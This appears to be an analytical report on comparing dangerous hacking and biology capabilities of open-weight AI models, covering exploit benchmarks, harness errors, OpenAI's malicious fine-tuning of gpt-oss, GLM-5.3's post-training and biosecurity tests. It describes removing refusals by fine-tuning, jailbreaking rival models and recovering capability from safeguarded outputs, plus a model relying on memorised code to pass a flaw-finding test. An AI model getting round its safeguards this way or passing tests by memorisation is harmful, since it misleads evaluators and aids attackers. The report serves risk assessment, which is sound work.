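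Epoch AI tries to reduce this dependence on single tests with a hacking index. The index combines about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model builds exploits, using much the same method as Epoch AI's general index. Some of the scores come from developers' own reports. The index put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. It also cleared up a dispute over whether Mythos Preview was better than GPT-5.5. People who had said it was not were relying partly on tests where both models scored nearly the maximum, and partly on results from an early version of Mythos Preview that was about as good as GPT-5.5.

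GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 are much further apart at writing exploits than you would expect from their general scores. Epoch AI's October estimate of the open-weight lag in hacking, six to seven months, is close to some estimates of the general lag, but that doesn't make general scores a good guide for comparing two open-weight models, because a lag describes only the best open-weight model available at the time.

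### Whether hacking is a separate skill or a harder test

Supporters of general scores can reasonably reply that Terminal-Bench 2.1 barely separated the models, since seven of the eight in Z.ai's table scored between 85.0 and 88.8. Perhaps GLM-5.3 was always the more capable model, and ExploitGym was the first test hard enough to show the difference.

Results on Terminal-Bench 3.0 support this reply. It is much harder than version 2.1, and GLM-5.3 scores 28.3 on it, against a score of 17.4 that is probably Kimi K3's. GLM-5.3's odds of solving a task, the measure CAISI uses for its ratings, are about 1.9 times Kimi K3's on Terminal-Bench 3.0 and 2.0 times on ExploitGym. The five models in the table also rank in the same order on both tests. A developer who had looked at a harder general test might have predicted the gap in hacking.

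Other results fit the reply less well. DeepSWE is not saturated, because its scores run from 46.2 to 72.7 in Z.ai's table, and GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 are level on it. And if one ability drove both Terminal-Bench 3.0 and ExploitGym, the gaps between other pairs of models should carry over just as neatly. They do not. Fable 5's odds of success are about 1.3 times GLM-5.3's on Terminal-Bench 3.0 but 2.3 times on ExploitGym. GLM-5.3 is nearly as good as Fable 5 at difficult computer work in general and well behind it at writing exploits. (Agents' Last Exam, another hard general test, puts GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 within a point of each other, but it also puts Fable 5 level with GLM-5.2, so it probably doesn't separate strong models well.)

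Five models and a handful of tests are too few to settle the question, particularly when one of the figures is uncertain and different teams tested different models. The most likely explanation is that hacking skill depends mostly on a general ability to complete long, difficult computer tasks and partly on something specific to hacking. If so, harder general tests would reveal only some of the differences in hacking skill between models.

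Saturation is also a problem for hacking tests. On CyberGym, GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher than Fable 5, although Fable 5 is much better at turning flaws into exploits. Epoch AI suspects that CyberGym is essentially saturated. It estimates that about 5% of the flaws have descriptions too vague to work from, and the instructions don't make clear that the model must use only the flaw described. A developer could pick CyberGym, report near-equal scores with a rival, and truthfully say that it had compared hacking skills directly. So evaluators need tests of the later stages of an attack, such as writing exploits, where the strongest models still differ.

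### How direct tests can go wrong

In the Japanese institute's first test, GLM-5.3 scored 0.61 out of 16. GLM-5.2 had scored 2.80 under the same conditions, so the new model looked much less dangerous than the old one. The institute then read the records and found that GLM-5.3 had submitted nothing for scoring on 32 of the 41 flaws. It changed three settings in the harness, the software that passes tasks and results to the model. These settings mainly affected whether the model could see its own earlier reasoning. GLM-5.3 then scored 8.34 and GLM-5.2 scored 3.37. The institute changed all three settings at once, so it can't tell which one mattered.

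A low score on a direct test can mean that the model can't do the task or that the evaluator has set it up badly. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use such a test to declare two models equal, or one model safe. The institute investigated GLM-5.3's score of 0.61 because it was so odd. It might not have investigated a score of 3. The institute also concluded that a failure under one set of conditions doesn't prove that a model lacks the ability, because people who use open-weight models can change the tools and the set-up.

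Hacking tests can be contaminated too, because ExploitBench, ExploitGym and CyberGym all use known flaws, and analyses and repaired code for many of them are public. The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on finding flaws that researchers had planted in open-source code. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reported that code the model had reconstructed from memory played a part in about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Sometimes this code gave the model an early clue, and sometimes it only confirmed what the model had already found. Cutting off internet access doesn't prevent this, because the code is in the model's memory. Irregular has seen closed models do the same.

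Memorization could widen or narrow the gap between two models' test scores, depending on what each was trained on, which nobody outside the companies knows. This is a weaker objection to tests of building exploits than to tests of finding flaws, because an attacker could use a working exploit against anyone who hasn't installed the fix, even if the model learned the method from a published write-up. But a test that mostly rewards memorization will overstate how well a model would do against flaws nobody has found yet.

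Evaluators also cannot always be sure which flaw a model used. The ExploitBench researchers checked how often a model earned its points through the intended flaw and found rates between 36.4% and 83.1%, depending on the model, as noze noted. This may not matter to an evaluator who cares about danger, because a model that gets in another way has still got in. It matters more if the score is used to judge whether two models are equally good at the same thing.

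ExploitBench runs V8 outside the browser. A real browser has further protections around V8, so an exploit that succeeds in the test would not by itself give an attacker control of somebody's computer. The public tests are also of little use for comparing how well the best models find flaws, since Epoch AI knew of no such test on which those models weren't already close to the maximum score. Open-weight models may already be close to closed ones at this skill. The startup AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. When the maintainers of curl, one of the most thoroughly checked pieces of software in the world, tried Mythos Preview, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. If many models can already find flaws, the marginal risk of a new release lies mostly in the later stages, where GLM-5.3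 and Kimi K3 differ most.

The harm people do with a model would be better evidence than any test, but that evidence comes slowly. By 6 October 2026, more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights were released, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model, according to the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, whom Blanco cites. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks is weak evidence either way, because victims often don't know which tools an attacker used, and a month is a short time to plan an attack, carry it out and have it traced.

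General tests are cheaper than direct ones, but the difference is smaller than it might seem. The Japanese institute's ExploitBench run on GLM-5.3 took about 74 hours and would have cost about $679 at commercial prices, or $17 a flaw. Designing a good test and building a safe place to run it cost far more, but once someone has done that, a developer has little reason to skip the test because of cost.

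### Why equal coders can be unequal hackers

One likely cause is the choice of tasks in post-training, the training that follows a model's initial training on large text collections. GLM-5.3 has the same base as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai credits all of GLM-5.3's gains to post-training. Z.ai calls the hacking ability "emergent" and says that it grew faster than expected as post-training expanded, which would suggest that it was a by-product of general improvement. But according to Axios, Z.ai also trained the model specifically to find flaws, by letting it practise on hacking tasks in controlled environments. Both could be true if this practice also made the model better at exploiting flaws, by more than Z.ai expected. Moonshot AI may have used its post-training for other things.

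Moonshot AI could also have deliberately held Kimi K3 back by keeping exploit-writing out of its training. This would explain the pattern, but it is a guess, because the joint AISI and CAISI assessment measured what Kimi K3 can do and did not examine what its developer left out. It also found that Kimi K3 attempted exploits and attacks when asked, which would be strange if the company had been trying to limit hacking.

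The most discussed explanation is distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot AI of using the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable to improve Kimi K3. The Decoder suggested that this could account for the model's uneven skills. Anthropic's filters block requests for advanced hacking help, so a company that collected Claude's answers would get many good ones on coding and general knowledge but few exploits. A model trained on those answers could match Claude on ordinary tests without learning to hack as well.

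The Decoder thought the institutes' results supported this account, because the institutes had to switch off the safeguards around American models to see their full hacking ability. That shows the ability is hard to copy from outside, but not that Moonshot AI copied anything. A company that had never used Claude's outputs could get the same pattern of scores by training mostly on coding.

The GLM models cast doubt on distillation as a general explanation. The White House argued in an April 2026 memorandum that models made by unauthorised distillation don't match the full performance of the original, even if they look comparable on some benchmarks. *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* replied that this was no longer always true. It cited GLM-5.1, an earlier Z.ai model allegedly distilled from Opus 4.6, which beat Opus 4.6 on a private test of finding and exploiting real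 flaws, including one that allowed an account takeover at a major American bank. The people who ran the test had found the flaws themselves, so the model is less likely to have seen them in training. If Z.ai did distil Opus 4.6, a company that distils can still build a strong hacking model, provided it adds suitable training of its own.

Post-training is therefore the best-supported of the three explanations, though Moonshot AI has not confirmed any of them. If it is correct, Kimi K3's low exploit scores are less reassuring. One company added this skill to a finished base model in a couple of months, so somebody else might be able to add it to Kimi K3, now that its weights are public.

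## The view that models should be compared by what they can be turned into

OpenAI's gpt-oss scored zero on a test of long written answers about creating biological threats, because it refused every question. OpenAI then trained a copy to stop refusing and to get better at biology, and the copy scored higher than human experts. Someone with the weights, enough money and the right skills could do something similar, so the zero is almost no evidence of how much danger releasing gpt-oss created.

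Some researchers conclude that evaluators should compare the most dangerous version of each model that a capable adversary could build. By that standard, Kimi K3's low exploit scores are not enough to show that it is less dangerous than GLM-5.3.

Wallace and colleagues argued for this view when they introduced malicious fine-tuning. Developers of earlier open-weight models had mostly estimated the risk of misuse by reporting how often the model refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues objected that refusal rates describe only the released model, and a determined attacker may train the refusals away or train the model directly for harm.

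The difference between a model's released version and its most dangerous version may also vary from model to model. *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, by Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, compared Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with and without their safeguards, at sizes from half a billion to 405 billion parameters. It found that removing the safeguards raised dangerous capabilities more in larger models. If two models of different sizes look equally harmless on release, one could therefore be much more dangerous than the other once somebody has modified them.

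### How capable the adversary is

The most dangerous version of a model depends on how much the adversary can spend. Let *C*(*m*, *b*) be the highest score on some dangerous task that anyone could get by spending *b* on further training of model *m*. If *b* is zero, the adversary has to use models as released, and evaluators can test those. If *b* is enough to train a leading model from scratch, the starting point hardly matters and every open-weight model is equally dangerous. A developer learns little about its own release from either extreme, so evaluators have to assume a budget in between.

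Wallace and colleagues assumed an adversary with technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect data on the dangerous subject, and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. (Reinforcement learning has a model attempt many tasks and strengthens whatever it did in the attempts that scored well.) They also assumed the adversary could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. These assumptions fit a well-funded criminal group or a small company better than a lone amateur or a large state.

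OpenAI used its best internal training software, which made the simulated adversary stronger in that respect than a real one of that size would be. The results of later training runs at other companies suggest that it may have been weaker in other respects.

### How OpenAI trained gpt-oss for harm

The study used gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models. OpenAI first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none of them. Its scores on general tests such as GPQA held up.

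For biology, OpenAI trained the model to search the web while it reasoned, because browsing had substantially raised scores on biology tests in its earlier work. It also trained the model on public and private sets of biology questions. In early runs, the model trailed human experts most at spotting mistakes in laboratory protocols, so OpenAI had o3, one of its closed models, put errors into existing protocols to make extra training data.

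For hacking, OpenAI gave the model a terminal with security tools and trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a deliberately flawed system to find a hidden piece of text. The model could also browse the web, but OpenAI blocked sites that contained solutions. It kept the professional-level puzzles out of training for the final test, which also included five cyber ranges.

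OpenAI compared the result with o3 and, in biology, with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The table gives the results reported in words or numbers by Wallace and colleagues and in OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss. SecureBio is a non-profit that studies biological risks.

| Test | Human experts | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against open-weight rivals |
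|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge: multiple-choice questions on practical know-how | 80% (experts' consensus answer) | One point higher | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA: finding mistakes in published lab protocols | 54% | Lower | Slightly higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response: long answers on biological threats | About 20% | Lower | Within the margin of error of all three |
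| TroubleshootingBench: finding mistakes in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | Lower | Significantly higher than all three |
| Four SecureBio tests, on average | Not given for the average | About equal | 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing; the other two not tested |
| Professional hacking puzzles | No human baseline | 3 points lower | Not compared |
| Five cyber ranges | No human baseline | Neither solved any unaided | Not compared |

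The two documents differ slightly on a few points. In the model card, o3 has the highest score on Tacit Knowledge too. Wallace and colleagues tested a near-final version of gpt-oss and warn that their figures are not exactly comparable with those for the release version. SecureBio, which also ran longer design tasks and manual tests, judged the fine-tuned model less reliable and less deep overall than o3, even though the two models had similar average scores on the four automated tests.

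The training helped much more in biology than in hacking. The fine-tuned copy of gpt-oss improved substantially on several biology tests, partly because it had stopped refusing and partly because it knew or could find more. Taking the most common answer from several copies did not raise its scores any more. On two of the hardest tests, ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench, it still scored below the human experts.

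The training raised the score on the professional hacking puzzles only slightly, and the increase could have been chance. The original model never refused the hacking tests, so removing refusals gained nothing. Browsing hardly helped, since the fine-tuned model didn't try to browse on 74% of its attempts, and browsing produced useful information only 4% of the time. Wallace and colleagues also tried three other methods, including training on successful solutions from a precursor to o3, and none added more than four percentage points.

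A patient attacker can also keep trying. Wallace and colleagues estimated how much this would help with the formula

pass@*k* = 100 · (1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^α)),

where pass@*k* is the percentage of puzzles that the model solves at least once in *k* attempts, and *p* is its chance of success on one attempt. If α is 1, the attempts are independent. If α is smaller, later attempts tend to repeat earlier mistakes. With α at 0.5, for example, 100 attempts are worth only 10 independent ones. Fitting the formula to their results, they estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. They thought an attacker might manage that many when searching public code for flaws in private, but probably not when trying to go unnoticed on somebody else's live system.

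### How the results supported the release

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, a model's biology capability is High if it gives novices meaningful help with creating known biological threats. OpenAI had placed o3 below High in both biology and hacking. The version of gpt-oss fine-tuned for harm scored below o3 on most tests, so OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss was below High even after that training.

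OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss would advance the biological capabilities of open-weight models. Because the fine-tuned model was generally the best open-weight model on the biology tests, Wallace and colleagues wrote that gpt-oss "may marginally increase" the capabilities already available. But on most of the tests, at least one rival was already at or near the level of gpt-oss without browsing. They concluded that the release would not "substantially advance the frontier" and treated this as a reason to release the model.

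The answer depended on when OpenAI made the comparison. The comparison at first relied mainly on DeepSeek R1-0528. Moonshot AI and Alibaba then released Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking during the testing, and OpenAI found that these two had caught up enough that gpt-oss was not a significant advance. The marginal risk of gpt-oss had fallen even though the model had not changed. Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of small steps like this could eventually take open-weight models to the High level, and that developers should therefore also consider absolute risk.

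OpenAI did not compare gpt-oss with rival open-weight models on hacking. Wallace and colleagues explained that even the most capable released models were well below the High threshold, so they used o3 as the only baseline. This is a reasonable argument that gpt-oss was not very dangerous by the standards of August 2025, but it doesn't show that gpt-oss was no more dangerous than Kimi K2 or Qwen 3.

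The conclusion changed a little in the version published in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, where Wallace and colleagues wrote that the results had led them to believe that the "net new harm" from releasing gpt-oss was limited. The study measured capabilities, but the harm that follows from them also depends on other things. Wallace and colleagues also listed factors they had not measured that could distinguish models, including how easy a model is to fine-tune and how often it makes things up.

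### Rivals tested without the same training

OpenAI fine-tuned only gpt-oss for harm. It tested DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking as their developers had released them, getting past refusals with jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into answering) and by asking repeatedly. It didn't give them the same browsing tools as gpt-oss. It also tested Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial product that seems to run on DeepSeek R1, as a rough guide to what browsing or extra training might add to an open model. OpenAI used a version of o3 without refusals for the biology tests and the ordinary version, which refused only 0.7% of the time, for the hacking tests.

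Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they underestimated what the rivals could be turned into, since they did not have the capacity to train each one. It is worth working out which way this biases the comparison. Let *D* be the true lead of the new model over a rival, meaning the difference between the most dangerous versions that an adversary could build from each. Let *u* be how far OpenAI's training fell short of the most dangerous version of gpt-oss, and *v* how far the rival's score as released fell short of the most dangerous version of the rival. Then

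measured lead = *D* − *u* + *v*.

If *v* is larger than *u*, the study overstates how far ahead gpt-oss is, which errs on the side of caution for a company deciding whether to release it. Wallace and colleagues expected this, because most differences in the set-up favoured gpt-oss. When a rival still came out ahead, they were therefore more confident that it really was more capable.

For biology this seems right, since gpt-oss got training, web browsing and special data, and its rivals got none of these. The argument would fail if OpenAI's training had fallen far short of what gpt-oss could do. Wallace and colleagues said it might have, because their training sets were small, their harness was simple, and they had not tried restoring the biology material that OpenAI had filtered out before training. Their hacking data also contained no previously unknown flaws in real software.

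The study also can't support a similar claim by a rival. To show that Kimi K2 was no more dangerous than gpt-oss, Moonshot AI would itself have had to train Kimi K2 for harm, because OpenAI tested that model only as released.

### METR's review of the method

Before the release, OpenAI asked SecureBio, METR (a non-profit that evaluates AI models) and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review its method. OpenAI limited the review to improvements it could make within 14 working days using data it could obtain. METR, which published its account in October 2025, read an early draft of the paper, a description of the training data and records of a test run on o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model. Its nondisclosure agreement required OpenAI's approval of the published account, and it removed one reference to the early draft at OpenAI's request. METR says the approval process did not change its conclusions.

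METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, the only one of the four main biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the expert baseline. The claim that o3, and therefore gpt-oss, was below High seemed to depend heavily on that test. METR asked OpenAI to check that the test was reliable and to train gpt-oss on data more like it, since a model trained that way might have passed the threshold.

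OpenAI adopted both suggestions. An earlier version of ProtocolQA overestimated models' performance, so OpenAI fixed the test and ran all the models again. It used the protocols with planted errors to meet the request for more relevant training data. It also gave a more precise description of the adversary it assumed, reported how scores changed with more attempts, and separated failures caused by refusals from those caused by a lack of ability. Readers needed that last distinction to tell how much of the biology improvement came from new skill.

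METR counted eight of its 17 recommendations as implemented, including five of the six urgent ones, while OpenAI counted nine. The two disagreed about how OpenAI decides that a model has reached High. METR had asked for clear criteria and considers the request only partly met. OpenAI said it uses a "holistic process" and told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but it did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them.

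This is a serious weakness, because "below High" was half of the argument for the release. Outsiders can check whether gpt-oss scored below o3, but not how far below the High threshold o3 was. If o3 was just under it, a modest error in estimating the most dangerous version of gpt-oss could have changed the conclusion.

METR also noted that it had not been asked about adversaries with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. Its example was a biology start-up that did major retraining for its own research and then published the new weights, which would let others use the added capability. The start-up need not intend harm, and anyone who misused its model would not need the start-up's money or skills.

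### What Z.ai's training added to GLM-5.2

A year after the gpt-oss study, Z.ai provided evidence of how much a model's hacking ability can change with further training. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out on 16 June 2026. On 14 August, 59 days later, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it made from the same base by post-training alone.

Z.ai's model card lists ExploitBench scores of 24.4 for GLM-5.2 and 54.4 for GLM-5.3. After correcting its test harness, the Japanese AI Safety Institute also found a large increase between the two models. According to 日本時事新聞, GLM-5.2 reached at least the middle of ExploitBench's five tiers on 5 of the 41 flaws, and GLM-5.3 on 31. The improvement is therefore unlikely to be a product of Z.ai's own testing.

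On this view, GLM-5.3 is roughly a test of what GLM-5.2 could be turned into. In June 2026, the score of 24.4 would have been a fair measure of what people could do with GLM-5.2 as released. But if Z.ai's training could raise the same base to 54.4, someone with Z.ai's resources could have built a version at least that capable. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 on the same test. A comparison in July would have shown Kimi K3 to be slightly better at writing exploits than GLM-5.2, though GLM-5.2 was already the starting point for a much better exploit writer. Nobody knows how much the same training would have improved Kimi K3.

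Accounts differ on which model Z.ai started from when it trained GLM-5.3. KrASIA, a business news site, reported that Z.ai had done its post-training on the same base, which could mean the model before any of GLM-5.2's own post-training. Constellation Research, a technology analyst firm, described GLM-5.3 as post-trained on GLM-5.2 itself. Outsiders have the finished GLM-5.2, so if Z.ai started from there, they could in principle repeat the process. If Z.ai started from an earlier version, outsiders would first have to overcome the effects of GLM-5.2's post-training, and might get less out of the same training.

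The 30-point increase contrasts sharply with OpenAI's hacking result, where special training hardly improved gpt-oss. The difference may have a lot to do with what the two companies trained. Wallace and colleagues noticed that gpt-oss rarely failed for lack of hacking knowledge. It managed its time badly, struggled with its tools, ignored hints and gave up on promising approaches too soon. They weren't surprised that training on hacking puzzles didn't fix these faults, because gpt-oss had already been trained extensively as an agent.

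Z.ai worked on these general skills directly. In a blog post that Constellation Research quoted, the company described moving from textbook-style programming problems to tasks modelled on the everyday work of engineers and researchers. KrASIA reported that some of the tasks resembled several days of a senior engineer's work and required access to computing clusters, storage, internal documents and code libraries. If this broader training caused most of the improvement, rather than the hacking practice Z.ai also gave the model, OpenAI trained its simulated adversary's model on the wrong kind of task. A real adversary might do better by training the model to finish long, ordinary software projects than by giving it more hacking puzzles.

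The comparison is limited because the models differ in age and size (GLM-5.3 has about six times as many parameters as gpt-oss-120b) and because OpenAI and Z.ai used different tests. ExploitBench awards points for partial progress, whereas a hacking puzzle counts only when the model solves it. GLM-5.2 may also have had unusual room for improvement. But it had already been trained for long tasks before its release, much as gpt-oss had, and it still improved a great deal. So earlier training of this kind is a weak reason to think that a model has little left to gain.

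A training run can more easily show that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. If a modest run produces a capable exploit writer, evaluators know that an adversary can do at least as well. If it doesn't, the model may have reached its limit, or the evaluators may have used the wrong tasks, too little compute or a poor harness. OpenAI tried several methods for hacking, and scores levelled off with all of them, but they all used the same kind of puzzle. A stronger test would vary the kind of training and the budget, and check whether scores stopped rising in every case.

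The GLM results are weaker evidence about biology. Z.ai's post-training raised the score on Terminal-Bench 3.0, which tests long computer tasks, from 4.6 to 28.3. The score on Humanity's Last Exam, which tests expert knowledge with very hard academic questions that the models answered with the help of tools, rose only from 54.7 to 62.5. Wallace and colleagues point out that many harmful capabilities depend on knowledge more than reasoning. An adversary may find it easier to teach a model to persist with an exploit than to teach it biology that its developer left out.

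### What an outsider can copy

Few people who download Z.ai's models have the resources of Z.ai, one of the leading AI companies in China, but they get the results of its training, the most expensive part of the work, for free. According to *GLM-5* (2026), Z.ai's technical report on the first model in the series, the company trained the base model on 27 trillion tokens of text, then taught it to handle much longer inputs in a separate stage, and then put it through several stages of post-training.

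The rest is harder to copy. Z.ai had to build realistic workplaces for the model to practise in and a way to mark each attempt, and let the model work for hours at a time. It also had engineers who had trained earlier versions of the same model. Wallace and colleagues thought even assembling some of their biology training data took more expertise than a novice would have.

Computing costs are also high for models of this size. The Japanese institute estimated that its ExploitBench run on GLM-5.3 cost $17 per flaw. At that rate, $1 million buys about 60,000 attempts, not counting the cost of the training itself. This figure is rough because an adversary with its own hardware would pay less per attempt and training tasks could be much shorter. It suggests that the seven-figure budget in the gpt-oss study would pay for a serious attempt at training a model like GLM-5.2 in one narrow skill, but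 probably not for repeating everything Z.ai did.

AI models can also do some of the work that used to require specialists. GLM-5.3 scored 39.8 on PostTrainBench, a test of how well a model can improve another model by training it, and GLM-5.2 scored 31.7. It is unclear how much this would help a criminal group, but a 2025 estimate of an adversary's skills may already be too low.

The marginal risk of one release can be large for some attackers and small for others, because their resources differ so much. An organisation as capable as Z.ai could have built something like GLM-5.3 from GLM-5.2, so the release of GLM-5.3 mostly saved it time and money. A small criminal group could not have done so, and the release gave it an ability it had no other way of getting from an open-weight model. To know who gains from a release, evaluators need to compare the models as released, because the small group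 simply uses whatever it can download, and also the most dangerous versions that could be made from them, because the capable organisation could build those.

The Japanese institute's reports show how quickly a comparison of released models can go out of date. On 2 October 2026 it reported, based on GLM-5.2, that the ability to write advanced exploits had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. By then, GLM-5.3's weights had been public for five weeks. On 30 October the institute reported that GLM-5.3 had beaten Claude Opus 4.8, one of the closed models in its earlier comparison, by 8.34 points to 5.22.

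### Training on a closed model's answers

An adversary can also use closed models to improve an open-weight one. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, trained open models on answers from a closed model whose safeguards were working, using only answers that looked harmless. They then tested the open models on tasks related to chemical weapons and measured how much of the distance to the closed model they had made up:

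share of the gap recovered = (score after training − score before) / (closed model's score without safeguards − score before).

The training recovered about 40% of the gap. It recovered more when the closed model was more capable and when there was more training data. Direct training on harmful material still worked better, so the closed model's safeguards reduced the help an adversary could get.

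The result has some weaknesses as a measure of real danger. The open models were from 2024. Another AI model did most of the scoring, although its preferences matched those of human experts 88% of the time on a sample. Somebody with high-scoring written answers might also be unable to carry out the work in a laboratory.

If the finding holds for newer models, how dangerous an open-weight model can be made depends partly on which closed models exist. A developer might estimate this at release using the best closed models available. The estimate could become too low a few months later, when a better closed model comes out, even though the open model's weights haven't changed. Two open-weight models that were equally dangerous at release could also stop being so if one learns more easily from the new model's answers.

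## Whether equal general scores mean equal knowledge relevant to biological weapons

GLM-5.3 is much better than Kimi K3 at writing exploits, but Kimi K3 seems to know more biology. On World-Class Biology, a set of research problems for specialists, Kimi K3 got 47.9% right and GLM-5.3 got 37.5%, according to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The two models are a tenth of a point apart on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a coding benchmark. A developer who called them equally dangerous based on that score would probably miss GLM-5.3's advantage in hacking and Kimi K3's in biology.

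### Why biology may differ from hacking

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* leaves open whether filtering the training data can limit hacking ability at all, because defenders need much the same skills as attackers. Much of the knowledge relevant to biological weapons is narrower, concerning particular pathogens and how to handle them in a laboratory. Most people who use a model to write code or summarise contracts never need it. A developer could leave most of it out of the training data with little effect on the benchmarks customers look at.

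Some laboratory knowledge is also hard to find in writing. This tacit knowledge is the know-how that people pick up by doing experiments. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the term lumps together skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic hand techniques in days with supervision, or weeks without, but needs years to learn to diagnose undocumented failures. So a model may know a lot of biology and still be of limited use to a beginner in a laboratory. However, the three researchers warn against relying on people's inexperience in the laboratory as a defence. They work at SecureBio, the non-profit that tested gpt-oss for OpenAI.

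### What the main tests measure

The easiest test to run is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), whose scores rose and fell with general ability in the *Safetywashing* study. Experts wrote its four-option questions about harmless facts that border on dangerous subjects. The questions are public, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns that contamination can inflate a model's apparent ability. Answer length also gives clues to the correct option. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right, compared with 25% for random guessing.

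WMDP also distinguishes poorly between the strongest open-weight models. On its chemistry questions, Reflection AI recorded 78.2% for GLM-5.3, 77.5% for GLM-5.2 and 77% for Kimi K3.

SecureBio and its partners have produced four harder tests. In three of them, each question lists four to ten statements, and the model gets credit only if it picks every correct statement and no incorrect one. Four statements allow 16 selections and ten allow 1,024, so guessing hardly helps. In the fourth test, World-Class Biology, the model writes its own answer and other AI models grade it against an expert's notes.

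| Test | Text questions | What it covers | Human result for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | 107 | Laboratory methods and troubleshooting in virology, without explicitly hazardous material | Experts scored 21.1% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 200 | Routine laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting | 33% beats the median expert |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (July 2026) | 100 | Laboratory work with pathogens that worry biosecurity experts | 31% beats the median expert |
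| World-Class Biology (February 2026) | 96 | Research problems that need rare expertise | 14% beats the average biologist with a PhD |

Reflection AI left out the full VCT's other 172 questions, which come with images. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had already outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties (METR, 2026). All 13 open-weight models that Reflection AI tested beat the human score on the Human Pathogen test, with scores from 48.3% to 61%, including gpt-oss, which was more than a year old by then. Whether a model beats experts is therefore no longer a useful way to tell models apart.

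These tests measure whether a model can answer a well-phrased question from somebody who knows the subject. Some newer tests ask the model to do part of the work. In ABC-Bench, also from SecureBio, a model uses software tools on DNA design problems, and one part tests whether the model can get a design past the checks meant to catch dangerous orders. Kimi K3 led that part with an average of 46.2%, while Reflection AI's own model, Beam, averaged 27.9%. But each part has only ten problems, and Beam's average rose to 51.6% when Reflection AI counted only the best of its three attempts at each.

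### How open-weight models compare

Developers publish far fewer biology scores than coding scores. SecureBio does not publish the questions in its harder tests, and *BioTIER* (2026), a paper on when models should refuse biology questions, notes that most leading AI companies run their own proprietary tests. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), for example, assesses the model using WMDP, the VCT, the Human Pathogen test and a private Meta test, and concludes that releasing the weights is unlikely to add to the risk of catastrophe.

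In an unusually broad comparison, the American company Reflection AI ran each of 13 models three times on every test at the model's highest reasoning setting, without tools for the question-and-answer tests. The company has an interest in the outcome, because it used the results to argue that releasing Beam, announced in October 2026, would add no material risk beyond what comparable open-weight models already posed. The table compares five pairs of models, and only the first three pairs have similar general scores.

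| Pair | GPQA-Diamond | Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Biology tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 / GLM-5.3 | 93.5 / 91.7 | 46.9 / 42.3 | 88.3 / 88.2 | World-Class Biology 47.9 / 37.5 |
| Kimi K3 / Qwen 3.8 Max | 93.5 / 92.6 | 46.9 / 43.6 | 88.3 / 86.6 | World-Class Biology 47.9 / 43.4; Molecular Biology 59.3 / 59.0; Human Pathogen 60 / 60 |
| Beam / GLM-5.2 | 90.6 / 91.2 | 36.0 / 40.5 | 80.1 / 81.0 | VCT 52.0 / 56.4; Human Pathogen 61.0 / 60.7 |
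| Kimi K3 / Inkling | 93.5 / 87.2 | 46.9 / 29.7 | 88.3 / 63.8 | VCT 50.5 / 55.5; Molecular Biology 59.3 / 51.8 |
| GLM-5.3 / Nemotron 3 Ultra | 91.7 / 87.0 | 42.3 / 26.7 | 88.2 / 56.4 | World-Class Biology 37.5 / 37.5 |

Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max are close on the general tests and nearly level on two of the three biology tests, which supports the view that general scores are a good enough guide. Comparing Kimi K3 with GLM-5.3 does not support it. Kimi K3 led by ten questions out of 96 on World-Class Biology, though the questions come in 46 groups that each share a scenario, so a different choice of scenarios might have shrunk the gap. But Kimi K3 also led by at least seven points on the Molecular Biology test, and *DRYLAB-Bench* (2026), which scores how risky the mutations that a model designs would be, put it ahead of GLM-5.3 in all three test conditions.

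A defender of general scores could reply that Terminal-Bench was the wrong general test. Kimi K3 leads GLM-5.3 on GPQA-Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam, which test knowledge, and also on biology. In Reflection AI's tables, Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max come first and second on both exams, on the Molecular Biology test and on World-Class Biology. A developer who used the knowledge tests and ignored the coding ones would have made a fair guess about general biology.

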